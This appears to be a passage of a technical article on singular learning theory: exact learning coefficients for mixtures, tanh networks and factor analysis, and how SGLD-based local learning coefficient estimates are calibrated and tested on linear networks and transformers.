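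The condition can fail if, for example, the incoming activations have no component in some direction, because a rank-one update that acts only on that direction is then undetectable. The optimal set expands to all factorisations of low-rank matrices that differ from the true update by an undetectable matrix. These low-rank matrices can have different ranks, and Ferry and colleagues show that the smallest coefficient may occur at a different rank from that of the true update. Examining the parameters that generated the data is therefore not always enough to find $\lambda$.

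In experiments on multilayer perceptrons and transformers, the forward–backward geometry varied strongly from layer to layer. A covariance could be degenerate overall without being degenerate along the low-rank directions that matter for the adapter. Two adapters with the same number of parameters can therefore have different learning coefficients in different layers.

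## Mixture models and three-layer networks with curved activation functions

In mixture models and in networks with a curved activation function such as tanh, the error $K$ comes from power series rather than from products of matrices, as it does in linear networks. Exact real log canonical thresholds are harder to find for these models, and for many of them only upper bounds are known.

### Two normals fitted to one

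A small mixture already shows most of the difficulty. The model is a mixture of two normal distributions on the real line, both with variance one:

$$p(x\mid a,b_1,b_2)=(1-a)\,N(x;b_1)+a\,N(x;b_2).$$

The data come from a single normal with mean zero. There are three parameters, so $d/2=3/2$.

The model matches the truth when one component has zero weight ($a=0$) and the other has $b_1=0$, with $b_2$ free. If $b_2\ne0$, small changes in $a$ and $b_1$ alter the density in two independent ways, so $K$ is comparable to $a^2+b_1^2$. The local learning coefficient there is 1, and hence $\lambda\le1$.

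The two means can also coincide, with $b_1=b_2=0$ and $a$ free. Let $u=(1-a)b_1+ab_2$ be the overall mean and $t=b_2-b_1$ the gap. To first order, only $u$ affects the density. When $u=0$, the gap raises the variance by $a(1-a)t^2$, so $K$ is comparable to $u^2+t^4$ and the coefficient is $3/4$, as in the binomial mixture. At the corner where $a$ is also zero, $K$ is comparable to $u^2+a^2t^4$, which again gives $3/4$. So $\lambda=3/4$, half of $d/2$.

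In *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, Hirose (2023) proves a general version of the volume estimate for $x^2+y^4$. For a sum of monomials, scaling each coordinate by its own power of $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound on $\lambda$, and the powers that give the smallest bound can be found by linear programming.

The prior matters more here than usual because the weight $a$ has a boundary at zero. Suppose the prior density behaves like $a^{\kappa-1}$ near that boundary, as a Dirichlet prior does. Switching off a component then gives a threshold of $\frac12+\frac\kappa2$, which is lower than the threshold from merging components when $\kappa<\frac12$.

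### Bounds for general mixtures

Yamazaki and Watanabe (2002), in *Resolution of singularities in mixture models and its stochastic complexity*, proved that mixtures have a smaller free energy than regular models. Their 2003 paper put a number on it. Let the model have $H$ components with $N$ parameters each, and let the truth have $r$ components. As Watanabe and Watanabe, in *Variational Bayesian Stochastic Complexity of Mixture Models*, state the bound,

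$$\lambda\le\begin{cases}\dfrac{H+r-1}2 & N=1,\\[2mm] (H-r)+\dfrac{Nr+r-1}2 & N\ge2.\end{cases}$$

The bound needs conditions on the prior, which a uniform prior on the mixing weights satisfies. For the two normals it gives 1.

In both cases the $r$ components of the true distribution contribute half their number of parameters to the bound, counting $r-1$ free weights. Each spare component adds $\frac12$ when $N=1$ and 1 otherwise, which is the smaller of two rough estimates. If a spare component has weight $a$ and the others reproduce the true density, the mixture density is at least $1-a$ times the true one, so $K$ is at most $-\log(1-a)$, or about $a$ when $a$ is small. The region $a<\varepsilon$ has prior volume proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the component adds at most 1. If the spare component instead nearly coincides with a true one, $K$ is at most quadratic in the $N$ differences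 between their parameters, so the component adds at most $N/2$.

Both estimates can be too high. For the two normals, the error grows like $a^2$ rather than $a$ as a component's weight $a$ increases from zero, and like $t^4$ rather than $t^2$ as merged components separate. For normals with fixed variance, a sharper bound is $(Nr+H-1)/2$, in which each spare component adds only $\frac12$ in any dimension.

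Variational Bayes is a fast approximation to the posterior that treats the parameters and the component labels as independent. With a uniform prior on the weights, its free energy has a coefficient of at most $(H-r)+(Nr+r-1)/2$. For $N\ge2$ this equals the 2003 bound, and Watanabe and Watanabe concluded that the approximation is close to the true posterior, but the match does not show this because the true $\lambda$ may be lower than its bound. Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, used the sharper bound for normals and found a gap of at least $(H-r)/2$ between the variational coefficient and $\lambda$, assuming that the variational coefficient attains its own upper limit, as it did in their simulations. For the two normals that coefficient is $3/2$, twice the true $\lambda$.

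Yamazaki and Watanabe obtained similar bounds for hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines. In *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2010) found an exact value for a Boltzmann machine with $L$ visible and $J$ hidden binary units, connected only visible to hidden, when all true weights are zero. If $L>J$, then $\lambda=LJ/4$, half the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters. The weights affect the visible distribution only through products of pairs, so the expansion of $K$ in the weights starts at fourth order.

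### The algebra that mixtures and networks share

A network with one input, one output and $H$ tanh units has the output

$$\sum_{i=1}^H a_i\tanh(b_ix)=\sum_{n\ge0}c_n\,x^{2n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^H a_ib_i^{2n+1}\Big),$$

where the $c_n$ are nonzero constants. A mixture of unit-variance normals has the expansion

$$\sum_{i=1}^H a_iN(x;b_i)=N(x;0)\sum_{n\ge0}\frac{\mathrm{He}_n(x)}{n!}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^H a_ib_i^n\Big),$$

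where $\mathrm{He}_n$ is the $n$th Hermite polynomial. In both, the parameters enter only through the sums in brackets, weights times powers. As before, the sum of their squared differences from the true values can replace $K$.

Aoyagi calls the singularities of such a function Vandermonde matrix-type, after the matrix whose rows are successive powers of a list of numbers. Her definition allows $M$ outputs and $N$ inputs. Each unit then has $M$ weights $a_{ki}$, and each $b_i$ is a vector whose powers become monomials in $b_{i1},\dots,b_{iN}$. The total degrees of these monomials increase in steps of $Q$, starting from 1 or another degree. Tanh networks have $Q=2$, because tanh is an odd function. Normal mixtures have $Q=1$ and $M=1$.

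The series is infinite, but finitely many sums are enough. With one input, the numbers $b_1,\dots,b_H$ are the roots of a polynomial of degree $H$, so every higher power sum is a combination of the first $H$.

Aoyagi's decomposition theorem, from 2009, then breaks the problem up. Near a given optimal parameter, sort the hidden units by the value of $b_i$. Units at different values affect the output in independent ways, so the local coefficient is the sum of one coefficient per group. (For tanh, $b$ and $-b$ count as the same value, since changing the sign of both $a$ and $b$ leaves a unit unchanged.)

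For example, let the true function be a single tanh unit and let the model have two, with one input and one output. One unit must reproduce the true one, and its two parameters contribute 1 to the coefficient. If the other has $b=0$, or has some unrelated $b$ and zero output weight, it adds $\frac12$, for a total of $3/2$. If both units have the true value of $b$, the total is $5/4$. The spare unit then adds only $\frac14$ because, as with the merged normals, separating the two units changes $K$ only at fourth order. The global $\lambda$ is therefore $5/4$, whereas half the parameter count is 2.

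Aoyagi found exact values in 2009 for every group with one input and any number of units and outputs. She had bounds for several inputs, and in 2010 she conjectured that they were exact. Her *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (2019) gives exact values for groups of one to four units at $b=0$, with any number of inputs and outputs. It uses a blow-up with fractional powers, which lets different coordinates shrink at different rates in one step. The value is $\min(M,N)/2$ for a single unit, but with four units it is already the minimum of a long list of expressions.

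### Poisson mixtures and non-negative weights

In a Poisson mixture, the probability of the count $x$ is $\sum_i a_ie^{-b_i}b_i^x/x!$, a sum of weights times powers without any expansion. Sato and Watanabe (2019), in *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity*, found its exact learning coefficient for $r$ true components and $H$ in the model:

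$$\lambda=\frac{3r+H-2}4\ \text{ for one-dimensional data},\qquad \lambda=\frac{Nr+H-1}2\ \text{ for dimension }N\ge2 .$$

Aoyagi had solved the case $r=1$. Sato and Watanabe showed that their 2018 upper bound is also a lower bound for every $r$. Because $K$ is not an analytic function of the parameters, they replaced the log-likelihood ratio with $p/q-1$, which is analytic, and checked that Poisson mixtures meet the conditions under which Watanabe had shown that this replacement is allowed.

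A spare component adds $\frac14$ to the real log canonical threshold in one dimension and $\frac12$ in higher dimensions. Merging it with a true component adds $\frac14$ for each of the $N$ coordinate gaps between them, while setting its weight to zero adds $\frac12$. The threshold increases by the smaller of these amounts, and merging gives the smaller amount only when $N=1$.

The word "simplex" in the title refers to the mixing weights, which are non-negative and sum to one. This restriction can change the coefficient. With one true component at zero, a group of four components in one dimension has coefficient $7/6$ by Aoyagi's general formula, which lets weights near zero take either sign, but $5/4$ by the Poisson formula. If weights can be negative, the spare components' contributions to the variance can cancel, so the gaps between the means can be larger for the same error. Non-negative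 weights prevent this cancellation. The argument uses only the mean and the variance, so it also applies to normal mixtures.

### Tanh networks with one input

When the true function is zero and the network has one input and one output, Aoyagi's exact result becomes

$$\lambda=\frac{H+i^2+i}{4i+2},$$

where $i$ is the largest integer whose square is at most $H$. The multiplicity is 2 if $H$ is a perfect square and 1 otherwise.

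| Hidden units $H$ | Half the parameter count | $\lambda$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 |

When $H$ is a perfect square, $\lambda$ is exactly $\sqrt H/2$, so a network with 100 hidden units and 200 parameters has $\lambda=5$. This reduction in $\lambda$ is much larger than the one depth produces in linear networks.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose all the input weights $b_i$ have size about $\varepsilon^{s/2}$ for some $s\ge0$. This takes up a prior volume of $\varepsilon^{sH/2}$. The sum $\sum_i a_ib_i^\ell$ then has size $\varepsilon^{s\ell/2}$, and it must be below $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If $s\ell\ge1$, that is automatic. Otherwise the output weights have to cancel, at a further cost of $\varepsilon^{(1-s\ell)/2}$. The total exponent is

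$$\tfrac12\Big(sH+\sum_{\ell=1,3,5,\dots}\max(0,\,1-s\ell)\Big),$$

with $H$ terms in the sum. Smaller input weights use up volume but make the higher powers negligible. For $H=4$ the exponent is 2 at $s=0$, falls to 1, and stays there for all $s$ between $1/5$ and $1/3$. This flat stretch is the source of the extra logarithm, hence $m=2$. The estimate by itself gives only an upper bound, and Aoyagi's blow-ups are what prove that nothing does better.

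### Kurumadani's counting rule

Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, from March 2026, extends the estimate to any number of inputs and outputs and to general analytic activation functions with value zero at zero. (ReLU has a kink and falls outside it.) For polynomial activations other than the linear case, the paper requires the true function to be zero. It describes the bound as a shopping problem. For spare hidden units with all their weights at zero:

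- the budget is the number of their input weights;
- each item is one power sum for one output, and its price is its degree;
- the stock at each price is $M$ times the number of monomials of that degree;
- the shopper wants at most as many items as there are output weights.

The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item. The local learning coefficient is at most half the sum of the number of items bought and the number of parameters in the true hidden units. The shopping problem and the choice of $s$ above are dual forms of one linear program.

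With one input, one output and $H=4$, the relevant terms in the expansion of tanh have degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7. The first two degrees add up to exactly $H$, and each of those two terms contributes $1/2$ to the bound, so $\lambda\le1$, which is the exact value. In general, the first $i$ odd numbers add up to $i^2$, which is why squares appear in Aoyagi's formula.

If the true function has hidden units, the spare units can also duplicate one of them. Kurumadani applies the rule at that point too and takes the smaller result. For tanh with one input, this minimum agrees with Aoyagi's exact value. With one output and up to nine spare units, duplicating a true unit gives a value no larger than setting the spare units to zero. Beyond nine, zero gives the smaller value, because only odd powers occur there and the exponents rise faster.

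The rule disproves Aoyagi's 2010 conjecture for several inputs. With two inputs, one output, six tanh units and a true function of zero, her bound was 3, the value from setting all the output weights to zero. The rule allots the 12 input weights to Taylor terms, lowest degree first, and each term uses as many weights as its degree. The two linear terms use 2 weights, and the remaining 10 cover $10/3$ of the four cubic terms. The bound is half the number of terms covered, so $\lambda\le\frac12(2+10/3)=8/3$, which is below 3.

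The rule's bound can also be larger than the true value. With a linear activation, the network is reduced-rank regression, and every item has value 1. For $d$ inputs, $d$ hidden units, $d$ outputs and a true map of zero, the rule counts all $d^2$ items and gives a bound of $d^2/2$. For even $d$, the true value is $3d^2/8$. The proof works in charts where the input weights are in general position and ignores points where the input weight matrix has lower rank. For this model, the minimum comes from matrices of rank $d/2$. Kurumadani shows that the bound is exact if the rank condition holds at every nonzero choice of input weights, and leaves the remaining points to future work.

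The problem also occurs with curved activation functions. For a tanh network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and a true function of zero, the rule gives 2, but Aoyagi's 2019 formula gives $5/3$. The lower value comes from input weights that are both small and nearly parallel.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among $p$ observed variables by $k$ hidden factors. The covariance matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(\psi)+\Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$, where $\psi$ holds the noise variances and $\Lambda$ is a $p\times k$ matrix of loadings. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, from November 2025, proves that if the true covariance is a generic one with $r\le k$ factors, then

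$$\lambda=\frac{p(k+2)+r(p-k+1)}4,\qquad m=1 .$$

The formula is easier to read as $\frac12d_r+\frac14(p-r)(k-r)$, where $d_r=(r+1)p-\frac12r(r-1)$ is the dimension of the model with $r$ factors. The first term is half the dimension of the model with only the true factors, as in a regular model. Each of the $k-r$ spare factors has $p-r$ loadings that each contribute $\frac14$ instead of $\frac12$, because loadings enter the covariance only as products of pairs. For a two-factor model of ten variables, $\lambda$ is 10, 12.25 or 14.5 when the true distribution has zero, one or two factors.

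Statisticians can use these values to choose the number of factors with the singular BIC of Drton and Plummer, which needs a learning coefficient for every pair of fitted and true model sizes. An R implementation now includes the coefficients for factor analysis. The formula holds only at generic covariance matrices, however. For the one-factor model, the paper examines all the singularities and finds special covariance matrices at which the learning coefficient is smaller than the formula gives.

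## Using the exact values to test estimates in developmental interpretability

Researchers in developmental interpretability look for stages in a neural network's training, partly by tracking an estimate of the network's local learning coefficient (LLC) across checkpoints. Nobody can calculate the true LLC of the networks they study, so they check the estimates on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists developmental interpretability among six research orientations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

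While $\lambda$ describes a whole model, the LLC, $\lambda(w^*)$, describes a small ball around one setting of the weights, $w^*$, which must be a local but not necessarily global minimum of the expected loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the LLC in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023; conference version 2025) as a measure of the complexity of a trained network. They interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights closely enough to halve an already small error.

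### Estimating the exponent from an average loss

In principle, one could read $\lambda(w^*)$ off the $\log n$ term of the free energy near $w^*$, but the free energy is an integral over millions of weights. The estimator of Lau and colleagues replaces the integral with an average loss:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The average runs over weights drawn with probability density proportional to

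$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The volume law explains why this works. Write $t=n\beta$, and ignore for the moment the pull towards $w^*$ and the difference between $L_n$ and the expected loss. If the volume with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the density of weights at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. The average excess loss is then

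$$\frac{\int_0^\infty\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac\lambda t,$$

and multiplying by $t$ gives $\lambda$. If the multiplicity $m$ is greater than 1, the result is too low by about $(m-1)/\log t$, which shrinks very slowly. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out an example with $K=u^2v^2$, where $\lambda=1/2$. At $t=10{,}000$, even perfect sampling would give about 0.43.

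The factor $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, and values below 1 flatten the posterior. At $\beta=1$, the weights' fit to noise in the data would shift the estimate by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Watanabe introduced the choice $\beta=1/\log n$ in 2013 for estimating the whole free energy. With this choice, the shift slowly vanishes, but $t=n/\log n$ still goes to infinity, so the draws concentrate where the loss is low.

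The term with $\gamma$ pulls the draws towards $w^*$. It stands in for the small ball in the definition, because a hard boundary is difficult to sample within. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the exponent stays the same under suitable conditions on $\gamma$. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\mu$, the contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{t\mu}{t\mu+\gamma}$$

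instead of $\frac12$, so a strong pull hides gentle constraints. A weak pull lets the draws drift to points with a different LLC. In the 2–2–2 linear network with a true map of zero, for example, draws that start where the LLC is 2 can reach points where it is $3/2$, and the estimate then mixes the two.

### Sampling and its settings

The remaining problem is to draw the weights. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from $w^*$, each step is

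$$w_{s+1}=w_s-\frac\epsilon2\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_s)+\gamma(w_s-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt\epsilon\,\eta_s,$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on a small random batch of data and $\eta_s$ is standard Gaussian noise. The user discards the early steps, known as the burn-in, and averages the batch losses over the rest. Each step costs about as much as a training step.

The formula leaves several choices to the user:

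| Choice | What can go wrong | Setting for linear networks of about 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\epsilon$ | Too small: the draws do not spread out and the estimate is too low. Too large: numerical error makes it too high, or the run crashes | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Number of steps and burn-in | Too few steps: the estimate is too low | 50,000 steps, first 90% discarded |
| Pull $\gamma$ | Too strong: it drowns out the loss. Too weak: the draws drift away | 1 |
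| Batch size | Small batches make the gradients noisy | 500 |
| Data points $n$, which also set $\beta$ | The estimate is only correct in the limit | 1,000,000 |

Lau and colleagues found that the step size mattered most. To check it, they calculate how often a related sampler with an exact correction for numerical error would accept the steps, and aim for 90 to 95%. A lower rate means the step size should be reduced, although the advice in their appendix is reversed.

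Good settings for one network do not carry over to another. Lau and colleagues used a step size 25 times smaller and five times as many steps for linear networks with about 100 million parameters as for those with about 1,000. Even among networks of similar size, a single step size produced widely varying acceptance rates, some low enough to cast doubt on the estimates. The user can compare the result for a linear network with a known answer, but has only indirect signs, such as a flat loss curve, for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

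### The first calibration and its flaw

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size classes, with up to about 100 million parameters and 40 layers. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced each matrix's rank to a random value. These weights defined the true map, so they were a global minimum. The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values across all six classes, even when they started from a minimum found by gradient descent, which suggests that using the same data for training and estimation did little harm.

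However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC over all global minima, and a random global minimum can have a larger one. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this distinction in their appendix and say that they did not expect the values to differ much.

The difference can be noticeable. In a network with ten layers of width 100, nine matrices might be invertible and one might have rank 50. The invertible matrices only change coordinates, so all 10,000 entries of the remaining matrix enter $K$ as ordinary squares, and the LLC is 5,000. Aoyagi's formula gives 4,437.5, so an estimate that matched it would be 11% too low. An error of this size is hard to see on a logarithmic plot that spans several orders of magnitude, such as the main figure of the calibration.

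The calibration therefore shows that SGLD estimates have the right order of magnitude in very large networks, unlike half the parameter count, but it cannot show that they are accurate to within ten per cent.

### A benchmark with known local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the flaw by constructing global minima whose exact LLC they could calculate. They also explain that a test is needed because existing proofs do not cover linear networks with two or more layers. Proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss grows, typically no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network is a polynomial whose degree is twice the number of layers, so two layers are enough to violate this condition. The proof that $\hat\lambda$ is correct for large $n$ does not apply either, because it requires a bounded region, which the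 Gaussian pull does not provide.

The benchmark has two kinds of test point, both in networks of equal width. At the most degenerate points, every matrix has the lowest rank the true map allows, and the LLC equals Aoyagi's minimum. At generic points, each matrix has its own random rank, and the rank pattern determines the LLC. Computing the LLC at generic points requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, and their number grows so fast with network size that Hitchcock and Hoogland stopped at about 10,000 parameters. For the most degenerate points, they used networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. In both cases, they applied random changes of basis to the layers to make the weights more realistic than matrices of zeros and ones.

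They compared five samplers. In the small networks, where both kinds of point were available, each sampler had its own pattern of errors:

| Sampler | How it moves | Most degenerate points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Same step size for every weight | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients | Slightly too high | Too high |
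| Adam-like SGLD | As above, with a running average of the gradient | Slightly too high | Too high |
| SGHMC | Momentum and friction | Accurate | Accurate, less scatter |
| SGNHT | Momentum and self-adjusting friction | Accurate | Accurate, less scatter |

A likely reason for SGLD's low values is that flat directions take a long time to explore. The draws should spread to a distance of about $t^{-1/2}$ where the loss grows quadratically, and about $t^{-1/4}$ where it grows with the fourth power. A random walk needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance, so the flatter direction needs about $\sqrt t$ times as many, or about 270 times as many with a million data points. Larger steps did not solve the problem, because more runs then failed numerically. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the high values of the RMSProp and Adam versions at generic points.

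In the large networks, they measured the relative error, the share of runs that failed, and the share of network pairs that the estimates ranked correctly. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, had a better combination of average error and scatter, and ranked networks more reliably. Their advantage was clear at 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.

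Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD to the Adam version because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to many times the theoretical maximum of $d/2$ and the loss spikes, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually. Their overall recommendation of the RMSProp version is based on results at the most degenerate points of large networks. In small networks, the two momentum samplers did best across both degenerate and generic points, and nobody has tested generic points in large networks.

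### From linear networks to transformers

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and its RMSProp version on a small four-layer transformer trained on a large collection of text. They estimated the LLC of single attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, by varying only one head's weights at a time. The RMSProp version gave similar LLC curves over training across a range of step sizes and had fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed outright, while SGLD could still return plausible numbers.

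This test can only show consistency, since there is no true value to compare with. A sampler can give consistent estimates that are wrong, as the RMSProp version did at generic points of linear networks. The benchmark is also easier than a transformer because the chain starts at an exact minimum and the model can represent the true distribution. Neither condition is likely to hold for a language model partway through training.

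Researchers have nevertheless used LLC estimates to study how transformers develop. According to Lau and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Jesse Hoogland and co-authors used them to detect transitions as in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt, forms. Detecting these transitions doesn't require the correct absolute value, but the estimate must respond to the geometry around the checkpoint.

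Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give reason to doubt this for larger models. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the pull and not the loss.

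They therefore drew weights only from a region in which the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task stayed almost the same. The loss there was very nearly quadratic, so its curvature determined the estimate. In effect, the estimate counts the directions with curvature above a threshold, which falls as the inverse temperature rises. There was no gap between large and small curvatures, so the count kept growing over the range tested and gave no stable value for the LLC.

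Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry with the roles of the model's 144 components (attention heads and multilayer blocks). At the end of training, LLC estimates from another sampler put the components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing each one, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Across 154 checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. Pairing each component instead with the median effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so much of the agreement is a shared trend. The comparison used saved checkpoints from a finished training run, so it shows that geometry and function changed together, but not that an LLC estimate could have predicted a change.

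### Checkpoints that are not minima

During training, the loss usually still slopes at the current weights, so the LLC is not defined there. The formula still gives a number, but the chain can move to weights with lower loss until the average loss is below $L_n(w^*)$, which makes the estimate negative. Cai trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the data, 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. With the lowest loss along the chain as the reference instead of $L_n(w^*)$, the averages were 235, 117 and 91. Between 40 and 100 passes, the estimate therefore rose with the first reference and fell with the second.

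An estimator by Toru Imai needs no reference. The volume law implies that the variance of the loss is about $\lambda/t^2$, so $t^2$ times the variance also estimates $\lambda$. Its weakness is that noise from random batches inflates the variance, whereas it would average out of a mean. Cai measures the loss on several batches at the same weights, estimates the noise from the differences and subtracts it.

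After 40 passes, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value. Removing it reversed the trend between 40 and 100 passes in all five networks. On average, the uncorrected value fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected value rose from 180 to 228. Even the corrected value is not an LLC at such checkpoints, because a straight slope with no curvature also produces variance. Cai's correction does not apply to Lau and colleagues' estimator, which uses a mean, and it has not been tested on transformers.

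### Only one kind of degeneracy

A more general objection to the benchmark is that linear networks are unusually well behaved. They lack the extra flatness that curved activation functions can produce. Hitchcock and Hoogland raise this point themselves and warn against extrapolating from linear networks without accounting for it.

One reply is that many applications need only relative values. Lau and colleagues, for instance, trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, and estimated the LLC with the same sampler settings within each comparison. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even where the training loss had reached zero. A constant percentage error in the estimates would not change this pattern.

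The benchmark supports the reply only in part. Its order-preservation test compares different networks, whose widths vary by a factor of four in the 10-million-parameter class. The LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, so many of these pairs are easy to put in order. Two checkpoints of one network may differ by far less. The error also varies with how degenerate the point is, which may be what changes during training. In the small linear networks, both SGLD and its RMSProp version would correctly show a fall in the LLC from a generic point to a highly degenerate one, but would exaggerate its size.

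Another reply is to test on more kinds of degeneracy. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, lists having to tune the sampler for each model among the drawbacks of SGLD, and instead measures flatness along one direction at a time. If the loss along a direction grows as the $2k$th power of distance, the Fisher information along it grows as the $2(k-1)$th power. The slope of a log-log plot of Fisher information against distance therefore gives $k$, and the direction's own coefficient is $1/(2k)$.

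In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where $k$ should equal the depth, the method gave 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. It also recovered the expected values of 2, 3 and 4 for artificially disabled hidden units with three different activation functions, a kind of degeneracy that linear networks cannot produce. But it works only where such a direction has already formed. Combining the directions into an LLC for the whole network requires knowing how the flat sets cross, which remains an open problem for large networks.
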